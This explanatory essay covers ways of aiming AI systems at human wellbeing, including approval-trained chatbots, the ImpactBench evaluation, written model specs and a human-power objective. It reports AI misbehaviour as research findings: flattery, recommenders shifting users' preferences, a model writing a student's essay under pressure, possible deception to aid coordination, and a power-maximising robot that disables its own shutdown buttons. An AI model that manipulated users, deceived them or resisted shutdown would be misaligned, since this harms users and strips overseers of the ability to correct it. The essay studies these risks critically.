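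The platform in this model is designed only to improve its users' wellbeing. It harms Ana only because it assumes that what she does is what she wants, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform distinguish content people consume on impulse from content they value on reflection. They also treat people's reflective preferences as their real ones, which is a form of preference laundering. That is usually reasonable, though some people disapprove of any time they spend on fun, even when it makes them better off.

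### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Chatbots are usually trained on approval. Pooling many people's judgements causes some problems, but another arises even with a single user, because each reply is judged before the cumulative effect of the replies is clear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest who has gone quiet is still keen. Each time, the chatbot gives the comforting reply that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, and any rater might prefer it, but after several weeks the replies have kept the user from facing the obvious conclusion that the other person has lost interest.

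In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was overly agreeable. Anderson and colleagues note that users then complained again when the assistant became cold. Some of those people presumably wanted different things, so no single level of warmth would have suited them all.

Benefit takes longer to measure than approval. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that wellbeing changes slowly while AI optimisation runs in fast cycles. If career advice takes a year to prove good or bad and a company updates its model every month, the company will have released twelve more versions before it learns how the first one did. Even then, it would have to work out which of hundreds of conversations affected the outcome.

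Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that look further ahead, in order of cost:

1. Score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. This is cheap, but someone has to check that the behaviour really does lead to better outcomes.
2. Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as the reward.
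3. Compare whole conversations by what happened afterwards, for example by whether the user came to regret a decision. This needs follow-up over weeks or months.

The first two are still proxies. The third is closer to what matters, but it requires people to keep telling a company about their lives.

### Raising the score by changing what people want

A longer horizon also creates a new problem, because it can reward a system for changing people's tastes. Suppose someone rates a varied feed 6 out of 10 every week. They would rate a feed of nothing but conspiracy videos 5 for the first three weeks and 8 from then on, because by then their tastes would have changed. A system that optimises next week's rating keeps the feed varied, but one that optimises the total over ten weeks switches to conspiracy videos, because their ratings add up to 3 × 5 + 7 × 8 = 71 and the varied feed's add up to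 60. This can happen without anyone designing the system to persuade people, as long as it learns that people who watch certain things give higher ratings later.

The standard remedy for optimising short-run approval therefore gives a system more incentive to change its users. Better outcome measures don't fully prevent this. An assistant can reduce regret by helping people choose well or by teaching them to expect less, and it can improve their progress towards their goals by persuading them to adopt easier ones. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that technology and social surroundings constantly shape preferences, and they give this as a reason not to align AI with preferences alone. The same objection applies to many wellbeing measures, including life satisfaction, because people's answers depend on what they have come to want.

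A partial safeguard is to score progress against goals that the user wrote down before the assistant had much influence, and to let only the user change them. That would remove the reward for quietly lowering someone's ambitions, but an assistant could still persuade the user to lower the written goals.

### The case for aiming at wellbeing anyway

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think developers would be wrong to respond to these problems by avoiding harm and leaving wellbeing alone. Their paper, *Positive Alignment*, grants that preventing harm is necessary but says that it sets a minimum standard and no higher goal. An assistant can pass every safety test and still leave its users a little lazier and more credulous each year. Rules against particular harms also tend to be written after the harm has happened, and nobody can list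 every harm in advance for a system that acts in many settings.

Optimising an AI system for one proxy for wellbeing, such as happiness or productivity, could distort the lives it was meant to improve, because good lives include struggle and sometimes suffering. One proposal is to build systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life, and let users and communities choose among them, instead of maximising a single score. The proposal also includes measuring whether people grow. On one such measure, an assistant succeeds when it helps someone finish a task and leaves them better able to do the next one alone.

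Anderson and colleagues make the narrower proposal that a company offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that it optimises and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. They would keep immediate preference as the target for coding or summarising. In the new mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks the problem through with them, or a coach who challenges them.

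The choice of role is the part that deals best with differences between people. If a widow wants company and a student wants someone to attack his argument, the average of those two roles could serve both of them badly. The same person may also want a concierge for a tax form and a coach for a drinking problem.

### Whether this is paternalism

Steering people for their own good without their agreement is paternalism, and both papers answer that charge by appealing to consent. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that somebody else has set. Anderson and colleagues would have the coach briefly explain why it disagrees, with reference to the user's stated goals, and let the user overrule it or leave the mode. This seems a complete answer for an adult who turns on the coach to be challenged. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a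 therapist and a mentor, whom adults choose and can leave, but they weaken their answer slightly by also comparing the assistant to a parent who refuses a child's demands for sweets.

Consent works less well for default settings, because most people never change them and the default assistant has to be blunt or gentle to some degree. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels steer people, and say someone should audit both.

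A user who has the right to overrule the coach can also do so on impulse, for example by switching it off at two in the morning to go on chatting. If the assistant always allows this, the coach fails when the user most needs it, but if the assistant refuses, it overrides a competent adult. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an assistant may resist someone's short-term wishes and leave the question open. The most defensible answer is probably to follow whatever the user arranged in advance, such as an hour's delay before the coach switches off.

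Someone who picks the coach has agreed to be challenged, but the company still decides what counts as improvement. Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction with Life Scale, among other instruments, for studies, but Krys and colleagues found that many people outside Western countries don't want the highest possible satisfaction. A coach trained to maximise satisfaction would push them towards a life they hadn't asked for. Having several goals, as Laukkonen and colleagues prefer, makes this less likely, but when honesty and comfort conflict, one still has to be weighed against the other.

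### Grading models on how they treat people

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure how AI models treat their users. It uses 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, of which 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as asking guiding questions, and 349 describe undesirable behaviour, such as flattery. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Running them all on ten models produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played every user and tried to make the model fail, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

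The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful. The models were weakest at supporting learning, where they showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 16.3%. In one conversation, a student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay. The pass rate for avoiding messages that invite the user to keep talking was 1.7%.

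The ranking depends on the weights. The table shows how often the four best models avoided undesirable behaviour.

| Model | Every conversation counts equally | Every benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

A list of harms compiled at Stanford supplies 109 of the 349 metrics for undesirable behaviour. It makes up 31% of the first score but 4% of the second, where a benchmark with only one such metric has the same weight. Neither weighting is based on how much the harms matter to people. The best model also depends on what a user needs. GLM-5.2 came ninth overall for desirable behaviour but first on a benchmark of creative support, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best at avoiding behaviour that fosters emotional dependence.

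The judging also has weaknesses. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models being judged, and it and its sibling Terra took the top two places in the main results. As a check, outside experts rated some of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. But on the four metrics where several experts rated the same conversations, any two of them agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether a model was helping someone learn. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also warn that the scenarios are stress tests, so the failure rates don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

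A bigger limitation is that simulated users don't have lives that can go better or worse. The benchmark records what the model did, and its designers decided beforehand whether that is good for people, so it can't show that the same behaviour helps Ana and harms Ben. Declining to make a decision for the user counts in a model's favour, but some people agonise over choices and would be better off with a firm recommendation. The scenarios vary the user's age and circumstances, but one language model plays every user, which probably makes them more alike than real people are. Researchers would have to follow real people for months, with and without a behaviour, to find out whom it helps. Dependence on an assistant also takes about that long to develop, so six turns can't show it.

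The results are already becoming a target. The project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, converts them into letter grades on an "AI Nutrition Label" and quotes a member of the European Parliament who calls the labels a shared tool for regulators and citizens. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 0.71 gets a B− and Claude Sonnet 5's 0.69 gets a C+. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use such failures in training. That might well improve the models, but it would also reward a model for adding an invitation to reflect to every answer, because the judge only decides whether the behaviour is present.

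### Written guidance in place of a number

Anthropic and OpenAI also try to describe good treatment of users in prose, in documents that Laukkonen and colleagues discuss. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in May 2024, ranks instructions from the company, developers and users in case they conflict. OpenAI updated it in December 2025 to instruct models to love humanity, be curious and be warm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, is about eighty pages long and relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. Its test for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether users would endorse that reliance on reflection.

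An objective written in prose handles differences between people better than a fixed metric does. Suppose two people ask for a working program, one who runs a bakery and wants the orders sorted by Friday, and one who is learning to code. A model optimised for a metric that penalises doing the work for the user would give both of them a lesson. A model applying the constitution's test would give the baker the program and the learner some help, because only the learner would regret having had it done for them. Nobody has to set a weight on learning in advance, but the model has to work out which of the two it is talking to.

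But written principles have to be turned into a number before training can use them. In one common method, a second model grades answers against the principles, and the first model learns to get high grades. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that when two principles conflict, the grader resolves the conflict in a way that nobody can inspect. Anyone can look up a benchmark's weights and dispute them, though the weights may be arbitrary. A principle such as "Be warm" also leaves the grader to decide how much warmth to reward, and a grader that rewards too much could bring back the flattery that OpenAI withdrew.

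It is also unclear who should have the authority to choose the wording. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the *Model Spec* where public opinion differed from its policy. It rejected some proposals, including custom political content, because of the risks. Such consultation makes the default more legitimate, but it doesn't help a user whose needs differ from those of most respondents.

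Training on written guidance and training on wellbeing measures fail in different ways, so a developer could train on the guidance and use the measures only to check the result. A measure catches more problems when the model hasn't been trained to score well on it. Public letter grades make it harder to keep the measures out of training, because they give every company a reason to train for higher scores.

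## Giving people options instead of choosing a state for them

An optimiser that picks a state for each person needs a measure of which state is best for them. Another approach is to score which states people can reach and let them choose. If Ana has a dial in her office, nobody else has to know that she does best at level 2.

### Capabilities

The best-known theory of this kind is the capability approach, which Amartya Sen began and Martha Nussbaum developed. It distinguishes functionings, which are what someone does or is, from capabilities, which are the functionings they could achieve if they chose to. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) stresses that a capability has to be concretely feasible. On that definition, a legal right to attend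 a school forty miles away is not a capability for a child who has no way to get there.

Under the capability approach, the girl who gave up on school has suffered a loss because she doesn't have the option of going, even though she no longer wants to. The carpenter has lost nothing, because he could study chemistry and chooses not to, and we don't have to claim that he would benefit from studying something that means nothing to him. An objective list with a minimum weight on knowledge couldn't support both conclusions. But if a school opens nearby and the girl, who stopped wanting to learn years ago, stays at home, her capabilities will have improved without any change in her life.

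### What a set of options is worth

An optimiser also needs a number for each set of options. Suppose Ana's employer could give her one of three offices, each with its own range of stimulation.

| Levels Ana can choose from | Number of options | Ana's wellbeing at the best of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 or 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 3 | −15 |

Counting the options is the simplest rule, and it favours the third office. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that it is the only rule meeting three conditions: all menus with a single item offer equal freedom, two items offer more freedom than one, and adding the same new item to two menus never changes which of them offers more. The first condition implies that Ana is as free in a room stuck at level 8 as in one stuck at level 2. That may be true of freedom, but it makes counting a poor guide to wellbeing.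 The count also depends on how finely someone divides the options, since marking a dial in tenths multiplies its levels by ten.

Someone could weigh the options by quality instead. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that Nussbaum identifies ten central capabilities that human dignity requires at a minimum, including bodily health, affiliation and play. Her list works well as a set of guarantees, but it is less useful to an optimiser that can't meet all of them, because it doesn't rank Dina lacking health care against Eli lacking company.

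The remaining possibility is to value each set by the option Ana herself ranks highest. An office offering only level 2 then ties with one offering 2 or 8, because she would never choose 8. But each set is then worth only as much as the state she ends up in, so the measure is w(a, R) again. Extra options add value only if her preferences might change. If there is a 30% chance that next year she will do best at level 8, as Ben does, an office fixed at 2 has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−26) = −0.8, while one offering both levels guarantees 10.

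Choosing can also be a burden. Some workers in Mas and Pallais's experiments would have given up pay to have someone else set their hours, so for them an extra option can have negative value.

### An objective based on people's power

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have turned this idea into a full objective function. They published one version as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and a revised one as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They don't try to compile a list of important capabilities, and their AI system doesn't guess what anyone currently wants, because people's goals change and behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably. It considers a wide range of goals that people might have. The revised version works as follows:

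1. A goal is a set of states of the world that would count as attaining it. Every possible state belongs to at least one goal.
2. A person's capability C for a goal is the probability that they would attain it if they pursued it, reduced by a small discount for each step of delay. The calculation allows for their mistakes and for how the AI system and other people behave.
3. A person's power is I = log₂(ΣC^ζ), where the sum covers all their possible goals. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.
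4. The combined power of everyone is P = −log₂(Σ2^(−ξI)), where the sum covers all the people. A higher ξ gives more protection to whoever has least.
5. Long-term power, in the simplest case, is L = −log₂ E[Σγᵗ2^(−ηP)], where E is the average over possible futures, the sum covers all moments from now on, and γ gives later moments less weight. A higher η makes temporary losses of power more costly.
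6. The system chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q measures the long-term power that would follow from the action.

The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1, which gives a higher score to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2 before the logarithm, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, scores only 4 × (½)² = 1.

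Random choice in the last step makes the maximisation "soft". At β = 5, an action that is better by one bit is 32 times as likely, so the system usually takes the highest-scoring action but sometimes takes others. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could push the missed aspects to terrible levels, as it did to diversity and community wellbeing in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender.

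Suppose Ana and Ben each have three possible goals, which are to work today at level 2, 5 or 8. We set ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and ignore mistakes and delays. If X₁ is the sum ΣC² for Ana and X₂ is the sum for Ben, their combined power is −log₂(1/X₁ + 1/X₂).

| Arrangement | X for Ana | X for Ben | Combined power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stuck at level 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ana stuck at 2, Ben stuck at 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
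| Ana controls a shared dial | 3 | ⅓ | −1.74 |
| A coin toss decides who controls the dial | 1⅓ | 1⅓ | −0.58 |
| Each has a dial | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |

When Ana controls the dial, the system treats her three goals as equally likely, so Ben has a one-third chance of getting each level and his X is 3 × (⅓)² = ⅓. His loss outweighs her gain. The system correctly ranks separate dials best without being told that Ana likes quiet.

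In the top two rows, Ana and Ben are far better off at their own best levels than when they share level 5, but the power objective scores both arrangements the same because nobody has a choice in either.

The number of options that gives someone the most power depends on how well they choose. If they are e^b times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option, that number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is six for b = 2 and nineteen for b = 3. At b = 2, a person with six options gets what they want 60% of the time, but a person with twenty gets it only 28% of the time and has less power.

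The same reasoning leads the system to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay brings a 1% loss. Obeying at once gives a capability of 0.89, and asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because it adds delay and another chance for error.

Heitzig and Potham tested the earlier version in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know the goal learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't test the rule for combining people's power.

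### Objections to maximising power

Including goals improves on an older measure, called empowerment, which counts how much a person's actions influence what happens. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two assistants for a person with four possible goals and three turns. One assistant blocks all the goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals. The person can flip one switch or none on each turn, which allows 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits of influence. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals, which allows 13 distinguishable sequences, or 3.7 bits. A system that maximised influence would therefore act like the first assistant, even though the person could not reach any of the goals.

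Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this mistake only if the list of goals is sensible. One of their axioms requires all goals to count alike, so a choice between eight colours of mug can add three bits of power, as much as a choice between eight careers. A system could therefore raise its score easily by multiplying trivial options, or by using a list that contains many of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that an objective of this kind can be gamed through the choice of its goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective on its own. As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them. That would distinguish careers from mugs, and Ana's quiet room from a noisy one, but the system would still have to learn what people want.

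The protection for the least powerful also has limits. If Ana and the others each start with two options, then at ξ = 1 no gain to one other person can justify reducing Ana to one option. Gains to two people can justify it, provided each ends up with more than four options. In general, gains to others can justify taking away Ana's second option only if more than 2^ξ − 1 people benefit. Protecting her against gains to a million people would take a ξ of about 20, at which the objective would be close to maximin. A constraint that gave Ana a right to the choice would protect it however many people stood to gain.

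The most worrying result is that the system may disable its own shutdown buttons. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In most cases it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because pressing that would permanently deprive people of its help. If it estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the robot disables a button only when doing so increases human power by its own measure. But people want a shutdown button largely in case that measure, or the robot's model of the world, is wrong, and the robot's own calculation doesn't protect them against that.

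The system might also deceive people about one another when false beliefs would help them coordinate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. By that definition, the deception would itself disempower them.

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to help one user on a small grid that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence than if the assistant had acted at random. The highest figure was for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. When the assistant instead maximised both people's influence together,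 the bystander's influence rose in about half of the layouts where ordinary assistance had reduced it, but the user achieved less. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people's influence equally and note that there is no established answer about whom to favour.

### Communities that people can leave

Nozick's framework for utopia gives people options without any central objective. People set up communities with whatever rules they like, and anyone may join a community that accepts them or leave one. The state only stops communities from coercing people or invading one another.

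Nozick based the framework on imagined worlds where people lose nothing by moving. Suppose Ben scores −26 in a quiet community that suits Ana, and could score 10 in a noisy one. If he would lose 40 units in the move, he will stay, although he would be 36 units better off once he got there. The quiet community looks stable, but only because leaving involves such a large loss. Bader concludes that stability is evidence of a good community only if people could leave without loss and nobody is forcing them to stay.

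He adds other ways a bad community can last. Its members may wrongly believe that a better one would collapse, or each may be waiting for the others to move first. Someone may know they should leave but lack the willpower. A community could even become stable by brainwashing or killing its unhappy members, because Nozick's definition of utopia depends only on the current members and their current preferences.

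These problems weaken the case for a minimal state, since a larger one could pay people's moving costs or help a group move together. A planner who wanted as many people as possible to live in a community they consider ideal might even force someone to stay if their community would collapse without them. Nozick's theory of rights forbids that, but it lets a community enforce a contract to stay on someone who has changed their mind. The argument from utopia would require letting them go. A reasonable compromise is to enforce such contracts only for short periods, or to let people leave if they pay compensation they can afford.

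The framework also cannot satisfy everyone's preferences about other people. Nozick uses the term "imperialists" for people who want to impose their way of life on others. They can live by their own rules among themselves, but the framework stops them from spreading those rules by force. Bader defends this without appealing to morality. He argues that preferences about one's own community can in principle all be satisfied together, whereas preferences about other people's communities often conflict, as the prude's and the libertine's did in Sen's paradox. This argument justifies stopping the imperialists, but it also excludes a grandmother's wish for her grandchildren to live nearby.

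### Children and people who can't leave

Children don't choose the community they grow up in, and by the time they can leave, it has shaped what they want. A right to leave at eighteen is worth little to someone who has never heard of anywhere else or can't read. Nozick recognised that children would need to learn about the alternatives and that some communities would object.

The US Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, argued that the children's own wishes mattered too, since a child who missed school might be barred from becoming a pianist or an astronaut. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important choices before children can make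 them.

No upbringing keeps every future open, because a child who spends years practicing the violin can't spend that time on gymnastics. But learning to read gives a child many more options while removing very few. Nussbaum generally wants governments to provide capabilities and let adults decide whether to use them, but she supports compulsory education for children because their later capabilities depend on it. Her exception for children also covers the girl who gave up on school, as long as the school opens while she is still a child.

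Some adults can't leave either. A man with dementia may not understand that he could move, and a woman who cares for her disabled brother may be unable to take him with her. Others are free to leave but have nowhere to go, because voluntary communities can turn people away, for example if their care is expensive. A right to leave protects these people only if someone has a duty to admit them, and voluntary agreement alone doesn't create that duty.

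### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes avoiding shared communities altogether. He divides the task of aligning AI with humanity into learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result, and he considers combining them the hardest part. His solution is to give each person a simulated universe run by a superintelligent AI, which continually adjusts it to that person's values. Ana's universe would be quiet and Ben's loud, and neither would have to compromise. People could undo actions they regretted, and if one universe's AI failed, the damage would stay inside that universe.

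The proposal works well for preferences about one's own experience but badly for preferences about other people. Yampolskiy expects the other inhabitants of a universe to be either simulated characters or real people who agree to share it. A mother who wants her actual son to be there and to be happy doesn't get that from an unconscious copy of him. If the copy is conscious, he is another person with values of his own, and the universe has to suit both of them. People who share a universe can "divorce" when they no longer agree. This is Nozick's framework, except that moving is easier, and Yampolskiy concedes that sharing makes the universe fit each person less well.

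All the universes would run on the same physical computers. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of them, but somebody still has to decide how much each person gets. He also imagines copying people from different points in their lives and giving each copy its own universe, so if every mind got an equal share, people could get more by making more copies. He leaves the allocation and the security of the outside world to future work.

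Yampolskiy's universes also raise the problem of the experience machine, because he suggests making users forget they are in a simulation so that they don't suffer from feeling that nothing is real. Forgetting would also take away a choice, since people who don't know there is an outside can't decide to leave. People could agree in advance to regular reminders, but these would reduce the comfort of forgetting.

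The proposal also lacks a measure of whether a universe is good for the person in it. Yampolskiy says such measures are notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse. He suggests asking people while they are inside, as they watch a recording from outside, or after they have tried other universes. These answers could conflict, and Sobel's argument about informed rankings suggests that trying other lives would change the person doing the judging. A universe that adjusts to its user can also change the user's tastes, and Yampolskiy simply assumes that the AI won't do this. So even if everyone lived alone, each AI would still need something like w(a, R) for its own user. The proposal removes only the need to combine these numbers across people, and only for people who want nothing from one another.

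### Trade between people with different values

People who have to share a world can still trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines when trade would give groups with different moral views most of what each wants. Suppose two groups divide 100 planets equally, so that each starts with 10 planets near Earth and 40 distant ones. One group wants only the near planets, for ordinary human communities. The other wants as many planets as possible and doesn't care where they are. If the first group swaps its 40 distant planets for the other's 10 near ones, it gets everything it wants, and the second group has 80 planets instead of 50. Ida and Jon made the same kind of trade when they paid Hal to take their night shifts.

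Now suppose both groups want as many planets as possible, one to fill with bliss and the other with wisdom. No swap can help both, but they could gain by sharing if a way of life combined the two goods. If a blissful and wise society gave each group 80% of what it could get from a planet on its own, sharing every planet would be as good for each group as having 80% of the planets to itself. Forethought doubts that such combinations will usually exist between groups whose demands never level off, because the best use of a planet by one standard is likely to be highly specific. Similar groups can do worst of all. For example, two groups may both value worship but follow different gods, so that neither sees any value in the other's worship.

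Threats can turn these gains into losses. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her something. Even if people rarely carry out such threats, the damage could outweigh the gains from trade, according to moral views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Trade also fails when a majority bans something that a minority values highly, or when so few people hold power that many views have nobody to bargain for them. On balance, MacAskill now estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5% to 10% of its possible value, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

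The outcome also depends on what people own at the start. Children, future people and digital minds may have nothing to offer, so trade helps them only if somebody else cares enough to pay. Forethought notes that even a small minority who cared about digital minds could bargain for better treatment if it were cheap enough. The same minority may be unable to afford more expensive improvements.

### Decisions that people still have to share

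People who live in the same place share its climate, its air and the diseases going round, so they can't each choose the conditions that suit them. Ana and Ben can buy headphones to deal with noise, but they can't have a hot climate for one and a cold climate for the other. For shared conditions like these, somebody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, using one of the rules for combining wellbeing or a vote.

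The same issue arises when a society decides how much to spend on freedom of choice. Suppose taxpayers could contribute 10 units towards Ben's moving costs of 40. He would then move, and after paying the other 30 he would score −20 instead of −26. The taxpayers would lose 10 units and Ben would gain 6, so a utilitarian who looked only at this year would refuse. A follower of maximin would pay, provided the taxpayers remained better off than Ben. If the move made Ben better off for several years, the utilitarian would pay too. Guaranteeing that anyone can leave a bad community therefore depends on the judgements about wellbeing that giving people a choice was meant to avoid.

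Somebody also has to set the rules under which people choose, including who owns what at the start, which threats are illegal, what children must learn, and what happens to people who never make a choice. If an office opens with every dial at level 5, Ana and Ben will each score 1 until they change their dials, and some of their colleagues will never change theirs. The employer has to choose some starting level for each dial, but it could ask each person on their first day or predict a level from how they worked before.
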